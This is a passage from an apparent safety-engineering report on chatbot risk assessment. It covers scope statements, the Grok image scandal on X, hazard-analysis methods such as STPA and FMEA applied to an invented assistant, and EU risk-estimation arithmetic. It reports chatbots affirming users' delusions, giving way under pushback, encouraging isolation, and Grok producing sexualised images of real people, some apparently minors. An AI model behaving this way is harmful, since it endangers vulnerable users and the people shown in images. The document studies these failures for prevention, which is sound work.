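The proposal dates from when ChatGPT was about three months old, so Khlaaf's lists have no entry for memory between sessions or for months of repeated use, both of which matter to the delusion hazard. The EU AI Act, adopted the following year, similarly defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, though nothing suggests that lawmakers took this from Khlaaf. The large labs' frontier safety frameworks start with the model instead and largely leave out the product it will go into.

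The comparison with cars is also limited because a chatbot may have no clear sign that it has left its domain. A car can often detect this using maps and rain sensors, and it can then slow down or hand over to the driver. The man's first question could be whether modern headlights dim automatically, which is well within the domain of any general assistant. By the third week he is asking who is signalling to him, and no single message marks the change. The definition of a chatbot's domain therefore needs to include a way to detect when a conversation has drifted out of it, and a rule for what the assistant does next.

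### Can a general-purpose assistant have a defined use?

The uses of a general-purpose assistant are hard to list, because people ask it for everything from recipes to tax advice to help with a divorce, and any list would soon be out of date. Khlaaf thought it unproductive to try to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task, so she wanted to assess one use at a time.

A company can cover more foreseeable uses by listing functions and groups of users instead of topics. An assistant might explain things, draft text, edit images, search the web, discuss personal problems and remember past sessions. Its users might include healthy adults, teenagers, people in a mental health crisis and people who are losing touch with reality. Six functions and four groups give 24 combinations, few enough to discuss in an afternoon. The delusion hazard arises when people who are losing touch with reality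 discuss personal problems with an assistant that remembers past sessions. It makes little difference whether the man talks about headlights, radio static or the names of his neighbours' Wi-Fi networks.

The company can also study data on how people use the product, which a kettle maker usually doesn't have. Once OpenAI had counted the users who showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, for example, it had to treat reliance as a foreseeable use, regardless of what it had built the product for. But usage data contains intimate material, so the company needs to protect people's privacy when sampling it, and automated detectors miss cases. The data also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. For that, the company has to look at similar products, complaints and warnings from outside.

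If the company still can't assess the risk of a particular combination of users and functions, it can restrict that combination. For example, if nobody knows how months of remembered conversation affect teenagers, the company can turn memory off for them until the effects are known. The restriction has to change the product, because a sentence in the terms of service leaves the function available to everyone who didn't read it. Restrictions also have a downside, because some teenagers would have benefited from an assistant that remembered what they were going through.

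These replies don't fully answer the objection, because people will combine functions in ways that no one listed, and a scope statement for a general assistant will always be less complete than one for a kettle. But this is a better reason to review the statement often than to do without it.

### The assistant that says it is not a therapist

Suppose an assistant has 20 million weekly users, and its terms say it is not a therapist and cannot replace professional care. The company's records show that 2% of users, or 400,000 people a week, discuss depression, panic or trauma with it. Many return to the same problem week after week, and some say they have stopped seeing their therapist.

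The company has a reasonable case for leaving therapy out of the assistant's intended uses, because it has not shown that the assistant can treat anyone, and listing therapy might look like a claim that it can. But the risk assessment should still cover therapy, because the records show that 400,000 people use the assistant for it despite the disclaimer. The assistant may even encourage this use, since it has a sympathetic voice, remembers personal details and has no waiting list.

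The company could accept therapy as an intended use and produce the clinical evidence this requires. Or it could block therapy conversations, but it is hard to distinguish treatment from talking about a bad week. Experts disagree on the distinction, as Liao and colleagues found when they tried to define "substituting professional care". Blocking would also turn away people who have nobody else to talk to at the time.

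A third option is probably the most defensible for a general assistant. The company lists therapy as foreseeable misuse and emotional support as an intended use, and states what support includes. The assistant may listen, give general information and help someone find a professional, but it may not diagnose, run a course of treatment or advise anyone to stop taking medication. The company can test each of these limits, and the assessment still covers the 400,000 people.

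### Grok and X: a failure of scope

The social network X shows what can happen when a company leaves a chatbot outside the boundary. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned X. Grok has been built into X since 2024, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*. Users could address Grok's public account in a reply to someone's post, and it would answer publicly.

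The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their service and its related systems every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. X had published three annual reports by the time of the scandal. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, an article about her forthcoming study, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. X produced the first in September 2023, about two months before Grok's launch, so the omission matters for the 2024 and 2025 reports.

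In the third report, X (2025) treated generative AI as an outside trend. It wrote that the wider use of such tools made people more likely to create illegal content and spread it on the platform. X also stated that all its products went through safety checks before deployment. The redacted public version does not name Grok.

X rated the risk from child sexual abuse material as high before controls. It judged its controls well managed, called the remaining risk a "low risk item", and put it in the lowest of three priority tiers. Many of those controls act after somebody uploads a picture, for instance by comparing it with databases of known abuse images, which do not include pictures Grok has just made. For gender-based violence, X rated the remaining risk as medium and acknowledged that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity.

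Because X's assessment excluded Grok, it could not include a control that stops Grok from generating a picture. X could answer that the assessment did cover Grok's pictures, because X's rules applied to all AI-generated content regardless of source. That is a fair description of X's moderation policy, but moderators can only remove a picture that already exists.

#### The images

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, using a new image-editing feature. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she found strangers asking Grok to put her in a bikini, though she had not asked the chatbot for anything herself.

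Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. The article also gives estimates by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the centre's counts. Bouchaud made a separate, slightly earlier count for the nonprofit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

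| Who counted | Images examined | Result | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger | None |
| *New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH (The Decoder) | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

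The best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an extrapolation from 101 images in the CCDH sample. Each represents about 230 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material is therefore stronger than this evidence supports. But even if only one in ten met the definition, Grok made more than 2,000 such images in 11 days.

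#### What X did

The first apparent admission came from the chatbot Grok, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The company put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

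On 8 January X began letting only paying users create images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Here too, the limits covered only one way of reaching the chatbot, and people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website.

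Removal was also slow. As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

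#### Was it foreseeable?

MediaLaws treats whether X could have foreseen the problem as the deciding question under the Digital Services Act, along with whether X assessed and reduced the risks adequately. The evidence that it could have is strong. xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, the month of X's third report. One expert told Vicens and Satter he had warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". Similar abuse was already common elsewhere, and one forum hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos at its peak in 2023. X had no usage data for the new editing feature, but it could have predicted without any that some people would misuse it in this way.

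Even if xAI had listed the hazard in its scope statement, it might have released the feature anyway, but it would have had to record that it accepted the risk. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and she argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it carried out and submitted the special assessment due before their release (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and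 that the Commission should stop platforms from treating integrated services as separate whenever they choose. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the €120 million fine X is contesting in court concerned other breaches, including deceptive blue checkmarks.

### A scope statement for an imagined assistant

The statement below is for Wren, an invented general-purpose assistant with four million weekly users. All the figures are invented too.

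| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Wren 3.2, consumer app and website, UK and Ireland |
| Inside the boundary | The model, which Wren's maker licenses from another company; system prompt; 90-day memory; two personas; web search; classifiers; age check; notifications; 12 human reviewers |
| Outside the boundary | Other companies' products that use the same model; the websites that search results link to |
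| Intended uses | Explaining, planning, drafting text, general health information, emotional support |
| Intended users | Adults, including adults with a mental illness |
| Others who could come to harm | Children who get past the age check; users' families and neighbours; people in photographs that users upload |
| Foreseeable misuse | Therapy; asking Wren to confirm the same suspicion night after night; working out medicine doses; undressing people in photographs |
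| Evidence | Three months of records from 20,000 users, with names removed: 410 sought emotional support, and 9 returned to one suspicion about other people on ten or more days. Also complaints, and incidents at other companies |
| Conditions of use | Wren may listen, inform and point to human help. It may not diagnose, treat, or confirm a suspicion it cannot check. If a user returns to the same suspicion on three days in a week, Wren stops using memory for that subject and a reviewer reads the conversations |
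| Restrictions in the product | Wren cannot edit photographs of people. Memory stays off when the age check is inconclusive |
| Not yet assessed | Voice conversations. The feature stays off until the company has assessed it |
| Reasons to revise | A new model, persona or image feature; any change to memory; an unlisted use by more than 0.1% of users; a serious incident at Wren or a competitor |
| Owner | Head of product safety, who reviews the statement every three months |

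## Finding the hazards

Hazard identification means working out what could go wrong, before measuring how often it does. A test suite cannot replace this step, because someone has to name a hazard before anyone can write a test for it, as OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy showed. Assessors start from the scope statement, which lists the parts, users and uses, and record the hazards they find in the hazard log.

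### Seven methods

| Method | How it works | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist or taxonomy | The team goes through a list of known harms | Hazards that others have already met | New hazards, and how a known harm would arise in this product |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | The team asks how each part could fail and what would follow | Outages, lost data, broken filters | Harm that occurs while every part works |
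| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | The team applies guide words to each function | Departures from the intended behaviour | Harm from the intended behaviour itself |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The team studies how the parts control one another | Gaps and conflicts between working parts | Anything missing from its diagram of the system |
| Red teaming | Testers try to make the chatbot misbehave | Specific failures that nobody predicted | Slow harm to ordinary users |
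| Simulated users | An AI model plays a vulnerable person | Failures that build up over many messages | Behaviour that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Interviews | Clinicians, users and families describe what they have seen | Effects on sleep, work and relationships | The exact replies that did the damage |

Checklists are quick to use and remind a team of what others have learned. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) applies one to the chatbot Woebot and finds that existing systems are weak on subjective qualities such as transparency and empathy. But a team won't learn from an item such as "over-reliance" that its own memory feature could turn a user's passing suspicion into a nightly topic of conversation.

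HAZOP is a structured brainstorming method from the 1960s. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, a team applies standard guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what the system should do. Suppose Wren, the invented assistant from the scope statement, has the function "respond to a worry about the neighbours". "More" might mean that Wren supplies evidence the man had not thought of. "Less" might mean a one-line reply that leaves him feeling brushed off. "Reverse" might mean that Wren insists the neighbours are harmless, which would be a serious mistake if one of them really was threatening him. The guide words work best when the team can say what a correct response looks like, which is often not possible in open conversation.

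Red teamers can change tactics as a conversation develops, which a fixed set of prompts cannot do. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teamers may still settle into stereotyped tactics, and that red teams and benchmarks both concentrate on openly harmful replies. A tester with only one afternoon is also unlikely to find harms that develop over months of pleasant conversation.

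Interviews can reveal what happens away from the screen. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) report in *Technological folie à deux* that two of them had seen chatbot-driven thinking in their UK clinics, among people with emerging psychosis and mania. Such observations can't prove that a chatbot caused an illness, but a hazard belongs on the list if there is a plausible route to harm. Users and their families identify other hazards. Liao and colleagues cite qualitative studies of companion apps that found emotional dependence, manipulation, and design that maximises engagement.

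### STPA on the example hazard

Engineers developed many of the older methods to predict accidents that begin when a part breaks. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but the parts control one another badly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration sent the computer a false touchdown signal, so it shut off the thrusters in mid-air and the lander crashed. In STPA terms, the computer's "process model", its picture of what it was controlling, was wrong.

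*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for the method, which has four steps. Engineers have only recently begun to apply it to advanced AI. The example below uses Wren 3.3, an invented update that adds a model router, software that decides which of two models answers.

#### Losses and hazards

A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. For Wren these include injury to a user's mental or physical health, injury to someone else, and the loss of a job, savings or a relationship. It then lists the states of the system that could lead to those losses:

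- H1: Over many sessions, Wren affirms a user's growing delusion.
- H2: Wren leads a user in real danger to doubt or ignore that danger.

The handbook's definition of a hazard includes "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions" (quoted in Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*). The team therefore assumes that the man lives alone, sleeps three hours a night and has nobody to notice. *RL-STPA* (2026) calls this worst-case approach an important feature of the method. Assuming the worst case lets the team list a hazard without knowing how common those conditions are.

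The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, a statement of what the system must not do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, starts from the hazard that safeguards do not match a model's actual capabilities and derives the rule that safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. For H1, the constraint is that Wren must not confirm a suspicion it cannot check, however many sessions the user spends on it. For H2, Wren must not tell a user that a danger is imaginary when it cannot check that either. From these two constraints, the team can already see that training Wren to contradict suspicious users would replace H1 with H2.

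#### The control structure

The team next draws a diagram of which parts act on which, and what information each receives. In table form, Wren's looks like this:

| Part | What it can do | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Change the system prompt; set the flagging rules | Test scores, complaints, reviewers' reports |
| Model router | Choose the default model or a slower, more careful one | The classifier's score for tonight's messages |
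| Safety classifier | Flag a conversation | Tonight's messages, and a count of the days on which the same subject came up |
| Memory | Supply notes from earlier sessions | Notes that the model has saved |
| Model | Decline to affirm the belief; suggest human help; save a note | The user's messages and the notes from memory |
| Reviewers | Send the user information about support; report patterns to the product team | Flagged conversations only |
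| User | Ask for something; object to a reply | Wren's replies, and what he sees from his window |

The right-hand column shows a weakness before the team has considered any failures. No part of Wren receives information about whether the man is sleeping or still has a job unless he types it. Memory is the only part that spans the two months, and it holds summaries.

#### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is an action that leads to a hazard by being absent, wrong for the context, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. The team goes through those four possibilities for every action in the table. For "decline to affirm the belief", they are:

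1. Wren never declines, and night after night it treats the signals as real.
2. Wren declines when the fear is true, for example when a woman says that her former partner is parked outside flashing his headlights.
3. Wren declines for the first time in week six, after the man has confronted a neighbour.
4. Wren declines, the man pushes back, and Wren gives way.

#### Loss scenarios and requirements

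In the last step, the team works out why each of these might happen. A saved note might be the reason Wren never declines. On the first night, the model saves "Neighbours signal to user with headlights; wants help tracking the pattern." On the twelfth night, the model receives that note from memory as background, and the man asks for a table of times and number plates. The model makes the table because the note states his belief as fact and the request looks like simple clerical work.

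The stalking victim could type almost the same words as the man. If Wren's maker has trained the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, the model may treat her fear as ungrounded because it can't check whether anyone is outside. She then stops recording her stalker's visits and doesn't call the police. A better response would suit both of them. Wren can say that it can't tell who is outside, ask whether the user is safe now, and suggest someone who can find out.

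Wren's delay could come from how the classifier counts suspicions. The scope statement's rule sends a conversation to a reviewer when a user returns to the same suspicion on three days in a week. The man talks about headlights on Monday and Tuesday, number plates on Thursday, and the names of Wi-Fi networks at the weekend. If the classifier treats these as three separate suspicions, none of them reaches the three-day limit. The router receives only tonight's score, so it keeps choosing the default model until he types a threat.

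The weakness behind the fourth action is well known. Dohnány and colleagues write that chatbots tend to reverse their positions too easily when a user challenges them, partly because developers train them on the ratings of people who like agreement. Even without a good argument, the man can truthfully tell Wren that it agreed with him last week, or open a new chat and ask again.

| | Requirement | Test |
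|---|---|---|
| R1 | Saved notes record an unchecked accusation as the user's suspicion, never as a fact | Run 200 sessions that contain accusations, and have a person compare each note with the conversation |
| R2 | Wren gives no verdict on a threat it cannot check, asks about immediate safety, and suggests someone who can check | Run 50 pairs of conversations in nearly identical words, with one deluded user and one stalking victim in each pair |
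| R3 | Wren flags a suspicion about the same people by the third day, even if the supposed evidence changes | Replay two-month scripts that move from headlights to number plates to Wi-Fi names |
| R4 | After declining, Wren keeps its position unless the user supplies evidence it can check | Have simulated users object five times, then open a new chat and try again |

A general test of "responses to delusional users" might have covered R4 and perhaps R1. It would probably have left out the stalking victim, since she isn't deluded.

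### An FMEA of the same system

An FMEA of Wren starts from a broken part and works forward to the effect on the user. Four of its rows might be:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Crashes, and messages pass without a score | Nobody sees the man's threat against his neighbour |
| Model router | Times out and falls back on the default model | He gets the less careful model during a crisis |
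| Reviewers' queue | Stops updating over a holiday | A flagged conversation waits four days |
| Memory | Loses its notes | Wren greets him as a stranger, and he has to explain everything again |

The first three are real hazards that the STPA of a single action did not produce, and they have ordinary engineering remedies such as alarms and backups. The memory row is harder to handle, because the FMEA treats lost notes as a failure and the team might add a backup to prevent it. But this man is in more danger when the memory works than when it fails, and a backup would make it more reliable.

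In all four STPA scenarios, the classifier, router and memory work as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the main contrast between the two methods: FMEA deals with broken components, while most accidents in complex software start with unsafe interactions between components that work as designed. An FMEA could list "affirms a delusion" as a failure of the model, but only after someone had thought of it, and starting from the components gives the team little help with that.

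### Simulated users built from real cases

STPA can suggest that a chatbot might give way under pressure, but finding out whether it does requires testing. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.

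The variations could differ greatly from the original case. In one real case, a 35-year-old man believed that a company had killed the chatbot he loved. The researchers used it to generate variations, including one in which an adult has persecutory thoughts about his neighbours and his chatbot accepts the threat as real and suggests being proactive. This variation closely resembles the example of the man with the headlights, although the original case did not involve neighbours.

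GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages, following clinical models of how each condition worsens. The researchers sent these messages to four AI models and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely. It judged that 37% of the replies made harm more likely. GPT-5 did best overall, but 21% of its replies at the first stage were harmful, compared with 7% at the fourth, when the signs were more obvious.

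The researchers then sorted the 51,693 harmful replies into fifteen patterns, which are more useful for identifying hazards than the percentages. In one pattern, 1,346 replies reinforced paranoia and distrust. In a much larger one, 6,720 replies, mostly from the psychosis scenarios, played down people's experiences as "coincidences" or "interesting observations". A team looking only for agreement with delusions would miss this pattern. Another consisted almost entirely of replies in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick repeated that it couldn't help.

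The design has several weaknesses. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated person got worse whatever the chatbot replied. GPT-5-mini judged each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could not have detected a chatbot abandoning a position it took ten messages earlier. OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and judged the replies, and one of them also ranked first, which makes the ranking doubtful. The patterns are still worth investigating, because a team can read the replies and judge for itself.

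Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested a real product, Replika, to observe how harm develops within a conversation, which interviews and surveys only partly reveal. With help from a clinical psychologist, they created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or the beliefs of the misogynistic "incel" community. Each user had an account and 40 introductory exchanges with Replika before moving on to riskier subjects, with up to 15 turns per subject. A second AI model checked that every message stayed in character. The study collected 1,674 user messages, each paired with Replika's reply.

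The researchers' classifier marked 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. The results for the depressed users show how much depends on which hazards a test includes:

| Subject | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |

A test suite that covered only suicide and self-harm would have given Replika a good score. In the withdrawal conversations, Replika told a user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Across the study, 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary.

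The percentages in the table are rough. Each is based on about 32 replies, and although the classifier agreed with human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250, a classifier that labeled every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time if 15% of replies are harmful. This imprecision matters less for finding hazards than for measuring them. The remark about not needing anyone else is enough to put "encourages isolation" on the list, whatever the true rate. The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI and found the same tendency to support users in risky plans.

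Neither study included a simulated user who both responded to the chatbot and showed signs of psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues included such users in SIM-VAIL, where an AI model plays 30 kinds of user and adapts to the chatbot's replies. In 810 conversations with nine models, concerning behaviour was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it also increased faster from turn to turn with them. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's behaviour remained measurably better for the next five turns, which supports R3's emphasis on timing. However, the conversations lasted at most ten turns. The researchers also tested the models without the memory and safety filters of the finished products, so the saved-note scenario could not have occurred.

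A simulator can also be wrong about people. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built theirs from 516 published therapy cases to make it more realistic. For each patient, one model maps how events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations affect one another, and another uses the map to speak as the patient. Some links stay hidden until the conversation brings them out. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5, higher than for three rival simulators. In long conversations with 42 of these patients, GPT-4o carried the most risk of the three chatbots tested and Claude Opus 4.5 the least. The researchers caution that patients who seem realistic to clinicians may not behave like real ones, and that the safety results are only as valid as the simulator.

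### A precedent: the Codex hazard analysis

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), published four months before ChatGPT appeared, describes a hazard analysis that Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues carried out at OpenAI. It covered Codex, a model that writes computer code. Khlaaf is the safety engineer who later proposed operational design domains for AI.

The team first measured what Codex could and couldn't do, because a risk assessment normally assumes that the engineers already know how a system fails. It then looked for hazards from six sources: the model's applications, its alignment with what users intend, the product's design, the law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. For each hazard, the team's sample log gives a trigger, the effects, a risk rating, the controls, the rating after those controls, and a way to verify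 the controls.

In one entry, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex continues in the same style, adding defects that could leave the finished software open to attack. The team rated this "unacceptable" before controls such as security tools and further training, and "undesirable" after them, so senior managers would have to decide whether to accept the risk. As in the delusion case, the model builds on the user's mistake.

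Some of the ratings are unconvincing. Another entry lowers the severity of helping someone build a weapon from "catastrophic" to "major" because of limits on how much code a user can generate, with no explanation of why generating code more slowly would make the weapon less deadly. But the log includes the reasoning behind the ratings, so readers can challenge it.

The team also listed losses it thought could apply to all language models, such as "encouraging suicide in a therapy setting" and affirming violent behaviour in such a setting. Specialists could therefore foresee these harms without any data from ChatGPT. The original Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), says OpenAI shared its analysis partly "to encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis". OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations contains no comparable log.

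### When to stop looking

A list of chatbot hazards, like Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, is never complete. Dohnány and colleagues argue that nobody can test every situation, because users can type an essentially infinite variety of things and the same input can produce different replies.

A team can still know when it has finished a round of work. Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. Someone has to fill each entry with a specific unsafe action or a reason why none applies. Wren's control structure has 12 actions, each with four types of unsafe action, so the round ends when all 48 entries are filled. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a similar formal structure for loss scenarios, so that reviewers can look for gaps.

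The rule guarantees only that the team has covered its own diagram, so it helps to check the result against an outside source. One pattern that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found is replies that romanticise a user's attachment to the chatbot. Wren's table has no entry for this because the list of what the model can do omits "express affection". Adding it creates four more entries. If checking the other patterns reveals no gaps, the team has a good reason to stop. It has to reopen the list when the product changes or an incident after release reveals a new hazard.

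The amount of work required is a more practical obstacle. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

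AI models can do some of the drafting. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 145 possible losses, and the model then helped produce 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, which they merged into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated otherwise. Another was the lack of a central dashboard, which is unlikely to cause harm by itself. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools also cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test. An engineer has to review the draft, which takes much longer than generating it.

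### One entry in the hazard log

This is how the delusion hazard might look in Wren's log at the end of the search. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | H1, Wren 3.3 |
| Hazard | Over many sessions, Wren affirms a user's growing delusion |
| Hazardous situation | A user who is losing touch with reality returns to the same suspicion night after night, with memory on |
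| Possible harms | Lost sleep; loss of a job or relationship; psychotic crisis; suicide; injury to a neighbour |
| How it could happen | Memory stores a suspicion as a fact; the classifier restarts its count when the evidence changes; Wren gives way when the user objects |
| Found through | STPA; simulated users; interviews with two psychiatrists; a complaint from a user's sister |
| Conflicting hazard | H2, Wren leads a user in real danger to doubt it. The team tests every control for H1 against H2 as well |
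| Requirements | R1 to R4 |
| Evidence so far | R1: 31 of 200 notes stated a suspicion as fact. R2: not yet tested. R3: Wren missed the pattern in 14 of 20 scripts. R4: Wren gave way in 9 of 50 conversations |
| Likelihood and severity | Not yet estimated. In the usage sample, 9 of 20,000 users returned to one suspicion about other people on ten or more days |
| Controls | Proposed: new rules for saved notes; a classifier that tracks the people under suspicion as well as the subject |
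| Residual risk | Not yet judged |
| Owner | Head of product safety |
| Reasons to reopen | A new model or persona; any change to memory or the router; a similar incident at Wren or a competitor |

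## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

Wren's hazard log still has no estimate of how likely the delusion hazard is to hurt someone, or how badly. To make one, the team has to trace the chain of events from the hazard to an injury.

The man with the headlights might begin to suspect his neighbours, take the suspicion to the assistant every night, get its agreement, grow certain, stop sleeping, and attack a neighbour. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent the injury. The rate of bad responses covers only the step where the assistant agrees. A company could halve that rate and still see more injuries if a new memory feature tripled the number of people who discuss their suspicions at length.

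### The EU method for consumer products

EU product safety authorities have a standard method for turning such a chain into an estimate, which they use for toys, tools and other consumer goods. The current version is Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024. It builds on the guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which explain the reasoning in more detail. Both texts are written for national authorities, but a company can use the method in its own risk analysis.

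1. The assessor writes an injury scenario, which the 2024 rules call a harm scenario. It describes in three to five steps how the product comes to hurt someone, by the shortest path.
2. The assessor gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together.
3. The assessor assigns the harm one of four severity levels, from minor to life-threatening.
4. A grid combines the probability with the severity and gives a risk level of low, medium, high or serious.
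5. The assessor repeats the exercise for other hazards and other scenarios. The highest risk level counts as the level for the product.

The multiplication works only if each probability applies to the people who have reached that step. For three steps A, B and C, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

An affirmation rate measured across all users would be the wrong input, because the chatbot may agree with people who discuss a delusion much more or less often than with people who ask about recipes.

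An assessor can make almost any risk look small by splitting one event into several steps and giving each a probability of 50%, since five such steps have a combined probability of about 3%. The limit of five steps and the rule about the shortest path make this harder.

If good data are lacking, the 2019 guidelines suggest a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor tries a lower and a higher value for each input and sees how much the risk level changes. The 2024 rules leave this step out, but a chatbot company should still do it because several of its inputs will be guesses.

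EU product safety law covers mental health. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, assessors should consider the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for vulnerable consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) include chatbots among the products covered and state that a product should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. But the severity levels in the EU's 2024 rules mostly concern hospital treatment and disability, and none mentions mental illness. Authorities in Great Britain have their own method, *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), which includes psychological harm in its definition of severity and has a separate step for considering uncertainty.

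### A worked example

Every input below is invented, although the first is the same proportion as OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. The product is a general-purpose assistant with one billion weekly users.

| Step | Invented input | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| A user shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of all users | 700,000 |
| The user discusses the belief at length | 20% of those | 140,000 |
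| The assistant affirms the belief | 5% of those | 7,000 |
| The affirmation leads to serious harm | 0.1% of those | 7 |

Seven cases a week is 364 a year. At the same rates, Wren, with four million weekly users, would have about three cases every two years, so its maker could easily go a year without hearing of one.

If each of the last three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 cases a week (7 ÷ 27, if all three are too high) to 189 (7 × 27, if all three are too low). That is between about 13 and nearly 10,000 cases a year.

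Those extremes require three large errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and a factor of three covers 95% of the uncertainty in each input on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 3 to the power of √3, or about 6.7, which narrows the range to between 1 and 47 cases a week. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a team that takes its estimates from cases in the news will probably set all three too high, because the news covers long conversations in which the chatbot was agreeable and the outcome was disastrous.

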